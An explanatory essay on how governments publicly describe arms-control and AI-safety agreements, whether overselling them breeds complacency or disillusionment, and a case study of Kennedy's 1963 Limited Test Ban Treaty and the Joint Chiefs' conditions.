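# Public claims about arms-control and AI safety agreements, and whether overselling leads to disillusionment

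## What governments claim when they announce an agreement

When governments agree to limit weapons or manage the dangers of artificial intelligence, they usually produce a text setting out what each party will do and a public account of how much the agreement is worth. The public account comes from a president, a minister or a press office, often within hours, and the other parties do not have to approve it. People working on arms control have long argued about how much officials should claim in these accounts and what happens when they claim too much. The same argument is newer in AI policy.

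American presidents have made both modest and sweeping claims when announcing agreements. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), John F. Kennedy described a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. He told viewers, "This treaty is not the millennium," and said it would not end the threat of nuclear war. In June 2018, on returning from a summit in Singapore with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, Donald Trump wrote, "There is no longer a Nuclear Threat from North Korea." In another post, he told Americans to "sleep well tonight!" The Hill's *Trump* (2018) reproduces both posts.

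Critics of sweeping claims argue that exaggeration makes the public complacent and later, when the results disappoint, turns it against agreements in general. Others answer that a modest claim can fail to win enough support for a worthwhile agreement, and that people turn against agreements because a party broke one, regardless of what the president had promised.

Overselling here means claiming more for an agreement than its text, its verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping it) or the evidence supports at the time of the claim. Whether events later prove the claim true or false makes no difference. By this test Trump oversold the Singapore summit on 13 June 2018, regardless of what North Korea did afterwards. Disillusionment means a fall in public or elite support for an agreement, or for agreements in general, because results fell short of what people expected.

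### What each kind of instrument obliges anyone to do

Judging a claim requires knowing what the parties produced, and the document's title is a poor guide to that.

A treaty is binding under international law, but rarely from the moment it is signed. It normally needs ratification, or domestic approval, which in the United States takes the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Presidents also make binding agreements, called executive agreements, without going to the Senate. Either kind enters into force for the United States only after the country has met any requirements of domestic and international law and the president has formally consented to be bound (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A signing ceremony therefore often celebrates an agreement that does not bind anyone yet. Even a treaty in force may allow withdrawal. Kennedy told viewers that any party to the test ban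 could withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

A political commitment is a public undertaking that is not legally binding. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a document counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend to bind themselves legally, which excludes documents with only political or moral weight. The regulations give the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as an example of an excluded document. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* recounts that the leaders and representatives of 35 countries signed its sixty printed pages and declared their "determination to act in accordance with" them, while another clause stated that the text was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty is.

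Governments make agreements that no court can enforce largely because they are convenient. The U.S. government's *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a submission to the UN's International Law Commission, names flexibility as a main benefit, since states can record a shared understanding with little procedure. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* acknowledges that such texts may still carry significant moral or political weight, and advises negotiators to confirm with the other side that both understand the text as non-binding. Under a rule that the State Department (2023) issued to implement a new statute, the government must now also report "qualifying non-binding" instruments to Congress and publish them.

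A joint statement is a text that both sides approve and issue together, and the label does not determine its legal status. It may contain political commitments or merely describe a meeting, and it sometimes accompanies a treaty. In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow issued a communiqué separately from the test ban itself. The communiqué, now in the archive of the American Presidency Project, recorded their shared view that the ban was an "important first step" toward reducing tension, but this created no obligations. The statement issued in Singapore in 2018 accompanied no treaty. In the White House's *Joint Statement* (2018), North Korea "commits to work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula." The four numbered points do not set a date for denuclearization, define it or provide for inspections, and the two governments left implementation to later talks.

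A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side need not have approved. Comparing the two sides' readouts is an easy way to check a claim. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages, which match closely apart from the name: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round by or in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides disagreed about the name. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI. China's foreign ministry, in the statement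 that Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Readouts also omit things. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither side's readout of the May 2026 summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

An official's spoken account is weaker still. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. In the closest Chinese wording, which Rediff's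 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents alongside Bessent's, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is broader and doesn't mention armed forces. The leaders may well have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but outsiders have no text to hold either of them to.

In a company pledge, a firm makes a promise about its own conduct, such as testing its most capable models before releasing them. *Delimiting “Agreements” for International Law* (Hollis, 2024) argues that an agreement needs two or more participants and some shared expectations about their future behaviour, which excludes unilateral declarations. By that test, a safety pledge that a firm makes by itself is not an agreement. A regulator or a court may sometimes hold the firm to its pledge under consumer or contract law, but otherwise the firm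 can usually rewrite it at will.

### Four levels of claim

An official can make claims at four levels about any kind of agreement. In an invented agreement between two rival states, Norland and Sudria, each promises to warn the other within 48 hours if one of its laboratories loses control of an AI system, and to admit the other's inspectors to four named data centres twice a year.

| Level of claim | What an official might say | What it would take to support it |
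|---|---|---|
| What the parties signed | "We have signed an agreement on 48-hour warnings and on inspections at eight data centres." | The text |
| What they have carried out | "In the first year we exchanged three warnings, and inspectors made 13 of the 16 visits." | Records of warnings and visits, and some way to find accidents that nobody reported |
| How far the danger has fallen | "An AI accident is now much less likely to become a catastrophe." | An estimate of what would have happened without the agreement, covering dangers outside its terms as well |
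| What the agreement says about relations | "Norland and Sudria have put their rivalry behind them." | Years of conduct on matters the agreement does not touch |

On the day of signature, evidence is available only for the top row. Nobody has yet sent a warning or visited a data centre. Listeners care far more about the danger than about the terms, so governments are tempted to go straight from "signed" to "the danger has fallen" without asking whether anyone has carried out the terms. Most overselling takes this form. In Singapore, Trump's *Remarks on Signing a Joint Statement* (2018) called the text "a pretty comprehensive document", which overstated a text of only four points. The next day he announced the end of the threat, when North Korea had had about 24 hours to carry anything out.

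Even if both sides carry out an agreement in full, war does not necessarily become less likely, because that depends on what causes wars. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three explanations. In the first, arms industries and military establishments push governments into war, and an agreement helps by shrinking them. In the second, wars result from weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and an agreement helps by limiting those weapons while leaving defensive ones alone. In the third, certain aggressive states start wars, and an agreement helps by keeping the military advantage with their opponents. Deep cuts in armaments look like progress under the first explanation, but people who hold either of the others may think the cuts remove the forces that deter an attack. Scholars have not settled this, and the article criticizes much of the literature for referring to "peace", "stability"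 or "security" without explaining how limits on particular weapons would produce them. An official who declares that the danger has fallen is taking a side in this dispute, usually without mentioning that it exists.

Claims about relations between the parties go further still. The historian Richard Dean Burns argues in *Arms Control and Disarmament* that arms agreements could steady the military climate but could not by themselves resolve the parties' other quarrels. He also notes that specialists in the early 1950s began to say "arms control" instead of "disarmament", partly because the older word carried "utopian expectations". His account of the Rush–Bagot Agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, suggests that an agreement can do poorly at one of the four levels and still succeed at a further one. Compliance was mediocre, with violations and continued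 building of fortifications, and during the Civil War the US Senate voted to end the agreement. Burns nonetheless ranks it among the most successful American efforts at arms control, because it made both sides safer, saved them money and prepared the way for a political settlement in 1871. An official who announced in 1817 that the two countries had become friends would have been overselling the agreement, but the claim would have looked sound half a century later.

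Officials can distinguish between the levels when they want to. In a speech on the same dialogue with China ten days before his television interview, Bessent said that "we should harbour no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Three hypotheses

People who argue about overselling tend to run several claims together.

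- The lulling hypothesis is that overselling makes a public less willing to pay for defence or precautions. Kennedy worried about this in 1963. Nothing could do more damage, he said, than for Americans and their allies to believe "that peace has already been achieved".
- The disillusionment hypothesis is that overselling leads to a loss of support once results fall short, and that the loss harms later agreements.
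- The underselling hypothesis is that officials who claim too little lose agreements worth having, because voters and legislators see no reason to back them.

The public is lulled when it believes a government's claims about an agreement, and becomes disillusioned when it stops believing them. The same people can go through both, in that order, but evidence that they were lulled is not evidence that they became disillusioned. For example, if a poll finds voters relaxed about military spending a month after a signing, we can't use it to predict how they will treat the next treaty.

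Lulling and disillusionment also require different remedies. To prevent lulling, an official has to keep reminding people of the remaining danger, even if the agreement works perfectly. To prevent disillusionment, the official has to avoid promising results that may not arrive. If the underselling hypothesis is right, either remedy gives wavering senators a reason to vote no. The three hypotheses could all be true, in which case every way of announcing an agreement carries some risk.

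### The disillusionment hypothesis as a chain

Disillusionment is the hardest of the three to establish because each step in a sequence needs separate evidence: an official exaggerates, people come to expect more, they see the results fall short, they blame the exaggeration, and they give less support to the next agreement.

1. **Exaggerated claim.** The evidence is the official's words beside the text, the verification terms and what was known on that date. Later failure proves nothing here.
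2. **Raised expectation.** Surveys would have to ask what people expect from the agreement, before and after the announcement. Better still would be an experiment in which some people read a sweeping claim and others a modest one. Approval ratings won't do, because people can approve of an agreement from which they expect little. Listeners may also discount the claim at once. AFP's *Trump says summit ended N. Korea nuclear threat* (2018) noted, alongside Trump's boast, that critics found the Singapore document short on details about the weapons.
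3. **Visible shortfall.** Something has to happen that the public hears about and can compare with the promise. It need not be a breach. A North Korean missile test would not have violated any of the four points signed in Singapore, but it would have made nonsense of "no longer a Nuclear Threat". Overselling can thus create a failure where nobody has broken anything.
4. **Blame placed on the claim.** People might equally blame the other government for cheating, or their own for striking a bad bargain. To tell these apart one needs a comparison in which the agreement and the outcome stay the same and only the original claim varies. If support falls just as far after a modest claim, then the exaggeration did no extra damage, and those who say that broken agreements cause the backlash are right.
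5. **Lower support for the next agreement.** The fall has to show up in attitudes to a different agreement, and the analyst has to allow for whatever else changed in the meantime. A senator who opposes a new treaty because the other side has just invaded a neighbour is not disillusioned in this sense.

The fourth link looks to be the hardest, since history does not rerun the same agreement with a different speech.

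The full sequence also becomes less likely with each added step. Suppose, for illustration, that after an exaggerated claim each of the four later steps follows from the one before it 70% of the time. All four would then occur in about 24% of cases (0.7⁴). So the hypothesis could describe a real effect and still not fit most oversold agreements. A critic who documents an exaggerated claim and a treaty's defeat ten years later has shown the first and last steps but none of the steps between them.

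### Who is listening

It also matters whose support falls. Few voters will read the agreement, so the official claim may be nearly all they know about it, and they act slowly, through elections and the spending they will tolerate. Legislators can read the text, question the negotiators and vote. If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty, so disillusionment among a few dozen senators can matter more than a sharp drop in public support.

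Allies want to know whether the agreement trades away their protection. Kennedy was careful to say that any nonaggression arrangement in Europe would require full consultation with them. The other party watches for boasts of victory and for claims that it accepted obligations it did not. That is presumably why Kennedy insisted that the test ban reflected no concessions "either to or by the Soviet Union". The other party also addresses its own public. AFP reported that while Trump was declaring the threat over, North Korean state television was praising Kim for "opening a new chapter" in relations with the United States.

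Experts are usually the first to notice when an official's claims don't match what the parties signed, and they pass their doubts on to journalists and legislators. They are unlikely to become disillusioned themselves, since many of them expected little from the agreement.

Officials cannot address these groups separately, so a claim that wins over the 67th senator may also alarm an ally or embarrass the other negotiating government. Evidence about one group is also of limited use for understanding another. Researchers cannot use a survey of voters to explain why senators voted as they did, or a Senate roll call to establish what the public had expected.

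## Arguments for and against overselling

A president who has signed a treaty still has to win over two-thirds of the Senate, and by then it is too late to improve the text. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game that a leader plays at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one table. Legislators, agencies, interest groups and voters at home sit at the other, and any of these domestic players may be able to block a deal. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that people at home would approve, and a deal can survive only if it falls inside both countries' win-sets. Both countries must approve the same text, so if a senator insists on a change, negotiators have to take it back to the other country.

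### Why leaders oversell

A president who is a few votes short of ratifying a treaty can offer the doubters something outside the treaty or persuade them that the treaty is worth more than they think. Such concessions are expensive. Miller (1984) recounts in *Politics over Promise* that the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union only on condition that the administration back a broad programme of new strategic weapons. Persuasion requires no immediate concession, and exaggeration is the easiest way to persuade.

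Leaders have an incentive to oversell an agreement only after the talks end. During the talks, a leader gains by looking constrained, because the other side will concede more to someone who plainly can't get a worse deal approved at home. Putnam's example is the Panama Canal negotiations, in which the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. Once the treaty is signed, the same administration has to convince those senators that it got a great deal. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses archival research to challenge Putnam's theory, but even if the theory is wrong, a president still needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

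Miller argues that domestic politics had held back arms control as much as any other factor. Few offices in the Pentagon gain from an agreement, and the public likes arms control in the abstract but often cools towards a specific treaty. Election campaigns disrupt negotiations, and a new administration takes about a year to settle its own policy, so as many as two years in every four may be bad for negotiating. Miller concludes that only modest agreements survive all this. He was writing about results rather than rhetoric, but his argument implies that domestic politics also gives officials a reason to oversell these modest treaties, since they need as many votes as ambitious ones.

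Theodore Lowi, another political scientist, made a more general argument in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). Power in the American system is so divided that a president can rarely act without the consent of many people who have no particular reason to give it. To move them, he exaggerates the threat. He then cannot offer a small remedy for a danger he has called enormous, so he exaggerates the remedy too. On this view, overselling comes from the institutions rather than any one president's character, and a prime minister with a disciplined majority should need to do less of it. But leaders can resist this temptation. Kennedy also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate for the test ban in 1963, yet he told viewers that it was "not the millennium".

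Leaders also want credit from voters. "No democratic leader can govern any longer without demonstrating his devotion to peace," according to *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time. Miller notes that the first SALT agreement became useful to Richard Nixon in 1972, when critics of the Vietnam War were attacking him. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, describes Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger as rushing to get the agreement before that November's election. Four years later, Gerald Ford had the opposite incentive. Facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, he dropped the word "détente" and put the next SALT agreement on hold.

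It is doubtful that voters give this credit. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, finds little evidence that arms control affects elections in either direction. If he is right, leaders who exaggerate to win votes are taking a risk for very little gain, though they may keep doing it as long as they believe it works.

### Promises and results

David Trachtenberg, US Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 2017 to 2019, has made the most direct case that arms control was oversold. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg 2021) compares what administrations and their supporters told Congress and the public with what happened next. It covers agreements from 1972 through New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

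One of Trachtenberg's main examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Supporters reasoned that if the United States gave up such defences, the Soviet Union would not need to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Trachtenberg cites reports that Soviet strategic nuclear weapons instead grew from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. Barack Obama said that with New START, the United States and Russia were "setting the stage for further cuts". Russia has since rejected limits on its new strategic weapons and on its larger stock of shorter-range ones.

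This is good evidence that results disappointed, but weaker evidence of overselling, which depends on what officials could have known when they spoke. Trachtenberg's best evidence on that point is the 1972 Senate testimony of William Van Cleave, who had served on the American SALT delegation. Van Cleave said it was inconsistent to claim that the agreements would achieve their aims, but only if the United States also went ahead with new weapons that the agreements did not restrict. Senators could have weighed that objection before they voted, unlike evidence about the Soviet arsenal of 1987.

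Trachtenberg also cannot show how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties. As evidence that arms control failed, he cites Russia's use of force to change European borders and its nuclear threats against NATO members. That is a fair reply to New START's supporters, who promised that the treaty would improve relations with Russia, but it doesn't show whether the limits on warheads worked.

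A critic and a defender of arms control agree that officials exaggerated the cuts in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was supposed to reduce each side's long-range nuclear forces by 50 per cent. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, Bunn (1990), then editor of *Arms Control Today*, put the overall cut at closer to 10–20 per cent, because of exclusions and "clever 'counting rules'". A Congressional Budget Office report that Trachtenberg quotes put the reductions at only about half of the promised 50 per cent. Both estimates were made at the time and based on the treaty's terms, so the 50 per cent figure was overselling in the strict sense. Bunn still supported the treaty, for benefits that officials could have announced without exaggerating. It would halve the number of Soviet missile warheads, which he considered the most worrying part of the Soviet arsenal, and bring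 in wide-ranging inspections.

In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, Winter 1985/86), Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of nuclear arms control theory, complained that arms control lacked a coherent theory of its purpose and that interest had shifted "from the character of weapons to their numbers". He wanted each side to have weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate but could not destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike. Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes his article at length.

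Accurate numbers can mislead. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. An attacker who wants to aim two warheads at every enemy missile needs 2,000 warheads and has only 1,000. The countries then agree to keep just 50 missiles each, with ten warheads on every missile. Each has cut its warheads by half and its missiles by 95 per cent, but an attacker can now aim two warheads at each of the 50 enemy missiles by firing only ten of its own. A president could truthfully announce the deepest cuts in history. He would be overselling if he also said that the danger had fallen, because both countries would have more reason to fear a surprise attack.

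Schelling may have judged the negotiations by an aim that governments did not fully share. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that American leaders in the 1960s and 1970s also used arms control to manage the dispute over Germany, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and contain discontent within both alliances. But their public case for SALT stressed the stability of the nuclear balance. If Cameron is right, some of the disappointment arose because officials promoted the wrong benefit, rather than because they exaggerated the right one. An agreement might achieve what governments privately wanted and still look like a failure to people who had heard only the public case.

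Miller suggests another source of disappointment. By 1984, he writes, hawks were disillusioned because arms control had not protected American land-based missiles, and doves because it had not ended the arms race. He traces these hopes largely to the scholars who developed the theory around 1960, and attributes the poor results to domestic politics. People can therefore expect too much of arms control even when no president has oversold it. The pessimism of the mid-1980s also did not prevent the next agreement. According to Arms Control Wonk, many experts were predicting the death of arms control shortly before Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to eliminate intermediate- and shorter-range missiles.

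### What an imperfect agreement is worth

The argument for overselling is that a treaty sold with exaggerated claims may be much better than no treaty. Winning ratification could matter a great deal because, in Bunn's examples, ratified agreements were harder to abandon. The United States and the Soviet Union took several reciprocal steps to restrain their arms in 1963–64, and by 1990 only the test ban, which both had signed and ratified, was still in place. Reagan abandoned the second SALT treaty, which the Senate had never approved, with only moderate political damage. He also tried to undo the ratified ABM Treaty but found it politically impossible. Bunn argues that agreements also make it easier to confirm reductions and let each government justify its own cuts by pointing to the other side's.

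The ABM Treaty held for nearly thirty years before George W. Bush's administration announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw. If a few exaggerated speeches won the last votes needed to ratify a treaty that lasted that long, the exaggeration might seem worthwhile.

Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control at the White House from 2014 to 2017, makes a different case for imperfect agreements. He concedes that Russia has repeatedly violated its commitments, but says that good agreements have verification provisions that assume the other side will cheat, so that the United States can find out in time to respond. They also save money by providing information about the other side's forces. Without it, military planners tend to assume the worst and build more than they need, which gives the adversary a reason to do the same.

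Bunn and Wolfsthal establish only that some agreements were worth having, and neither defends exaggeration. Wolfsthal's case is modest, and an official could repeat almost all of it at a signing ceremony: the other side may cheat, we will probably notice, and meanwhile we will know more about its forces than we do now. To justify overselling, one would also have to show that speaking this modestly would have lost the vote, and that the votes gained by overselling were worth more than any later loss of trust.

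### Lulling and stimulating effects

Some critics fear that arms-control agreements lull countries into doing less for their defence. Sean Lynn-Jones's chapter in Carnesale and Haass's *Superpower Arms Control* (1987) also allows for a stimulating effect, in which an agreement leads a country to do more. According to a review in *Foreign Affairs*, the book's evidence did not show that agreements lulled the United States into spending less, "quite the contrary".

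Domestic bargaining explains much of how this can happen. Sceptics demand new weapons in return for their support, as they did over SALT. Trachtenberg notes that the Senate approved New START after receiving assurances that the Obama administration would replace the ageing nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Cameron says that successive American administrations also modernised their nuclear forces partly to convince nervous allies that the United States could still defend them. A limit on one kind of weapon can also shift competition to another. According to a talk to American diplomats that the Hudson Institute published, SALT's limits on missiles arguably encouraged both superpowers to put more warheads on each missile.

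This evidence counts against the simplest version of the lulling hypothesis, but higher spending does not prove that the public stayed alert. Legislators might buy weapons to satisfy a few senators while most voters stopped worrying. Promised modernisation also may not happen, and Trachtenberg complains that the United States often failed to follow through. The stimulating effect does undermine the claim that a treaty will save money. An administration that wins votes by promising new weapons can hardly also promise lower military spending without overselling.

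### When a strong claim binds a leader

Strong public claims may also help an agreement by making it harder for a leader to back out. The political scientist James Fearon developed the underlying argument in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which is about crises rather than agreements. A government that threatens war wants its rival to believe the threat, but a bluffing government would say the same thing. Making the threat in public makes it more credible, because people at home may punish a leader who backs down, a penalty Fearon calls an audience cost. A leader who doesn't intend to fight has good reason to avoid that risk. Fearon expected democracies to be better at sending such signals, because voters can remove their leaders.

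The same reasoning can apply to a promise to cooperate. At an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices from government control by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the bargain more than six months before he acted, so he could have taken their concessions and done nothing. Putnam reports that almost no one in the administration, including opponents of the policy, dismissed the pledge as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. Some of that damage would have come from foreign governments rather than American voters, so Bonn is only partly a case of audience costs. Putnam adds that the negotiators trusted one another to keep promises that were "clear and within [their] power".

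The penalty for breaking a promise and the chance of detection both matter, as a rough calculation shows. A leader keeps a promise when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*, where *B* is the gain from breaking it, *C* is the penalty if the public notices, and *p* is the chance that it does. If *B* is 3, a leader will keep a plain promise with a penalty of 10 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, because the expected penalty is 5. A grander promise might double the penalty to 20, but if it is also so vague that the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the expected penalty is only 2, and the leader breaks it.

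The Singapore statement's commitment to "work toward" denuclearization was vague in this way, since almost any conduct short of open refusal could count as working toward it. A claim that no outsider can check is no better, since *p* stays close to zero however precise the wording is. The claim that a danger has ended does not bind the speaker to do anything, and its truth depends largely on other people. The argument from audience costs therefore supports strong commitments about a government's own conduct, but gives very little support to strong claims about results.

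A leader may also respond to audience costs by hiding a failure instead of preventing one. According to the talk published by the Hudson Institute, Bill Clinton once admitted that American sanctions laws gave his administration an incentive to "fudge" its findings about other countries' weapons transfers, because an honest finding would have disrupted diplomatic relations. A president who has staked his reputation on an agreement has a similar incentive to ignore cheating by the other side.

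This argument assumes that voters notice and punish broken promises, an assumption researchers have tested in survey experiments. Supporters of strong claims therefore cannot dismiss the risk of a backlash, because the threat of one is what makes the claims binding.

### A model of lost credibility

A simple model shows how much trust a broken promise might cost. Suppose the public does not know whether its government is careful or prone to overselling. A careful government keeps 90 per cent of its promises and an overselling one keeps 50 per cent. At the start, the public gives a probability of 0.7 to "careful" and 0.3 to "overselling". The chance that it expects the government to keep its next promise is therefore

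0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Now the government breaks a promise. A careful government would do that 10 per cent of the time and an overselling one 50 per cent of the time, so Bayes' rule (the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives a new probability that the government is careful:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32.

The expected chance that it will keep the next promise falls to 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

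If the government had kept its promise, the probability of "careful" would have risen to 0.63 / 0.78, or about 0.81, and the expected chance that it keeps the next promise to about 0.82. One failure lowers that chance by about 15 percentage points, while one success raises it by about four. After a failure, the government has to keep three promises in a row to bring the chance back to its original level.

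The public in this model expected the government to keep its promise, so it learns much more from a failure than from a success. It isn't being unfair or dwelling on bad news when it reacts more strongly to the failure. The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed numbers.

| Assumptions | Expected chance at the start | After one broken promise | After one kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|
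| As above | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Careful governments keep 99% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Overselling governments keep 80% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Careful governments keep only 60% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Public starts out 95% sure that the government is careful | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The fourth row matters most for arms control. If agreements often fail because the other side cheats or a crisis intervenes, even careful governments will see many failures, and the public can learn almost nothing from one more about whether its leaders exaggerated. Overselling does the most damage where careful governments almost always deliver, because a failure there is stronger evidence of exaggeration.

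The model also assumes that people can tell whether the government kept its promise. If they can't, their trust stays at 0.78, which helps explain the appeal of vague claims. The model also describes trust in a single government, whereas the disillusionment hypothesis is about later agreements, which a different president may well negotiate. If voters blame only the president who exaggerated, his successor starts afresh, but if they conclude that arms control agreements in general don't deliver, even a successor who has promised nothing starts with trust at 0.63.

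## The 1963 test ban treaty and the fear of euphoria

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a good test of cautious messaging. Before the Senate debated the treaty, Kennedy told the public what it would not do, and the Senate approved it by a wide margin. But he also had to promise the armed forces more nuclear testing, and seven years later a prominent critic was still calling the treaty a delusion.

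The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to police them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the failed attempt to ban all tests. In 1958 a conference of scientists in Geneva concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). But small tests looked much like earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check. It first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow only two or three. American scientists had made the dispute worse in 1959 by announcing that far more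 earthquakes resembled nuclear tests than the conference had thought. Years later they found they had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes.

American instruments could detect tests in the air or under water without anyone entering the Soviet Union, so the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban the kinds of tests they could already monitor.

### Kennedy's claims and their limits

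In his televised address of 26 July, Kennedy made claims at all four levels, and he stated a limit at each.

| Level of claim | What Kennedy claimed or hoped | The limit he stated |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties signed | A legal obligation to stop testing in three environments | Underground tests could continue, and the treaty did not touch stockpiles, weapons production or wartime use |
| What they would carry out | Cheating would gain little, and a quick breach was unlikely | Tests in deep space might go undetected for now, so the United States had to be ready to resume testing |
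| How far the danger would fall | Much less testing, less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers and a slower arms race | The threat of nuclear war would remain |
| What the agreement said about relations | It might mark "the end of one era and the beginning of another" | Both sides would first have to gain confidence in working together, and the Communists would keep their ambitions |

Kennedy said the treaty "will not" reduce stockpiles or resolve all conflicts, but he introduced each of its four main benefits with "can", as in "can be a step" towards lower tension. He was much less restrained about the danger. He said a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour, and he spoke of children with cancer in their bones. Yet he mostly avoided exaggerating what the treaty would do, whereas Lowi's theory holds that a president who describes so large a threat has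 to exaggerate the remedy too.

Kennedy oversold the treaty in two places. He said that the powers had for the first time agreed to bring "the forces of nuclear destruction under international control", although, as he explained moments later, the treaty required no international body. He also said that it "will radically reduce" the testing that both sides would otherwise conduct. Nothing in the text limited the number of underground tests, so the treaty could not guarantee a reduction, regardless of how much the two governments went on to test.

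Kennedy's later claims were no grander. His *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) called it the "first concrete result" of 18 years of effort to limit the arms race. In July he had called the treaty an "important first step", but on 12 September, in *The President's News Conference* (1963), he called it a "small step towards peace", though one with "significant gains".

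### The Joint Chiefs and the four safeguards

Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. Burr and Montford judge that a treaty would have failed in the Senate if the Chiefs had testified against it.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the draft treaty then under discussion. They argued in a memorandum to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, that the Soviet Union could secretly test small weapons underground while the United States kept its word, and that America needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to stay ahead (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963). They had earlier approved the negotiations, but Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide and biographer, wrote that they had assumed a test ban was only a diplomatic pose (quoted in the New York Review of Books, May 1970).

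Kennedy discussed the Chiefs' opposition with McNamara and their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, on 9 July, before the final talks in Moscow began. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum (2007) later released a recording of the meeting. The day after Kennedy's address, Taylor sent the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, a list of questions. *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (1963) asks whether the treaty had any military advantages or had to be "justified on other grounds". Taylor also asked whether the United States could prove Soviet cheating without revealing its detection methods.

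By 12 August the Chiefs supported ratification. The limited treaty let the United States test underground too, which answered part of their objection. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they still expected some military disadvantages, because the United States would not catch up in the largest weapons, while the Soviet Union could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. They decided political gains could outweigh these disadvantages, because the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

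The Joint Chiefs of Staff's most serious reservation was that they feared "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance" and make the allies less willing to pay for their common defence. McNamara also warned senators against being "lulled into a false sense of security" and cutting the military budget.

The Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards, which Taylor presented to the Senate:

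1. **Underground testing.** The United States would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the tests, told The New York Review of Books that testing would cost $1,834 million over the fiscal years 1964 to 1971, or about $229 million a year.
2. **Weapons laboratories.** The government would maintain modern laboratories and research programmes that could attract and keep good scientists.
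3. **Readiness to test in the atmosphere.** It would keep the facilities to resume these tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or if national security required it.
4. **Monitoring.** It would improve its ability to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The AEC's figures cover only the testing. General Earle Wheeler, the Army's chief of staff, told senators that the safeguards would cost money "over and above" an already sizable military budget. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force expected the treaty to increase the budget. In the exchange reproduced in The New York Review of Books, neither general gave a cost for the other three safeguards.

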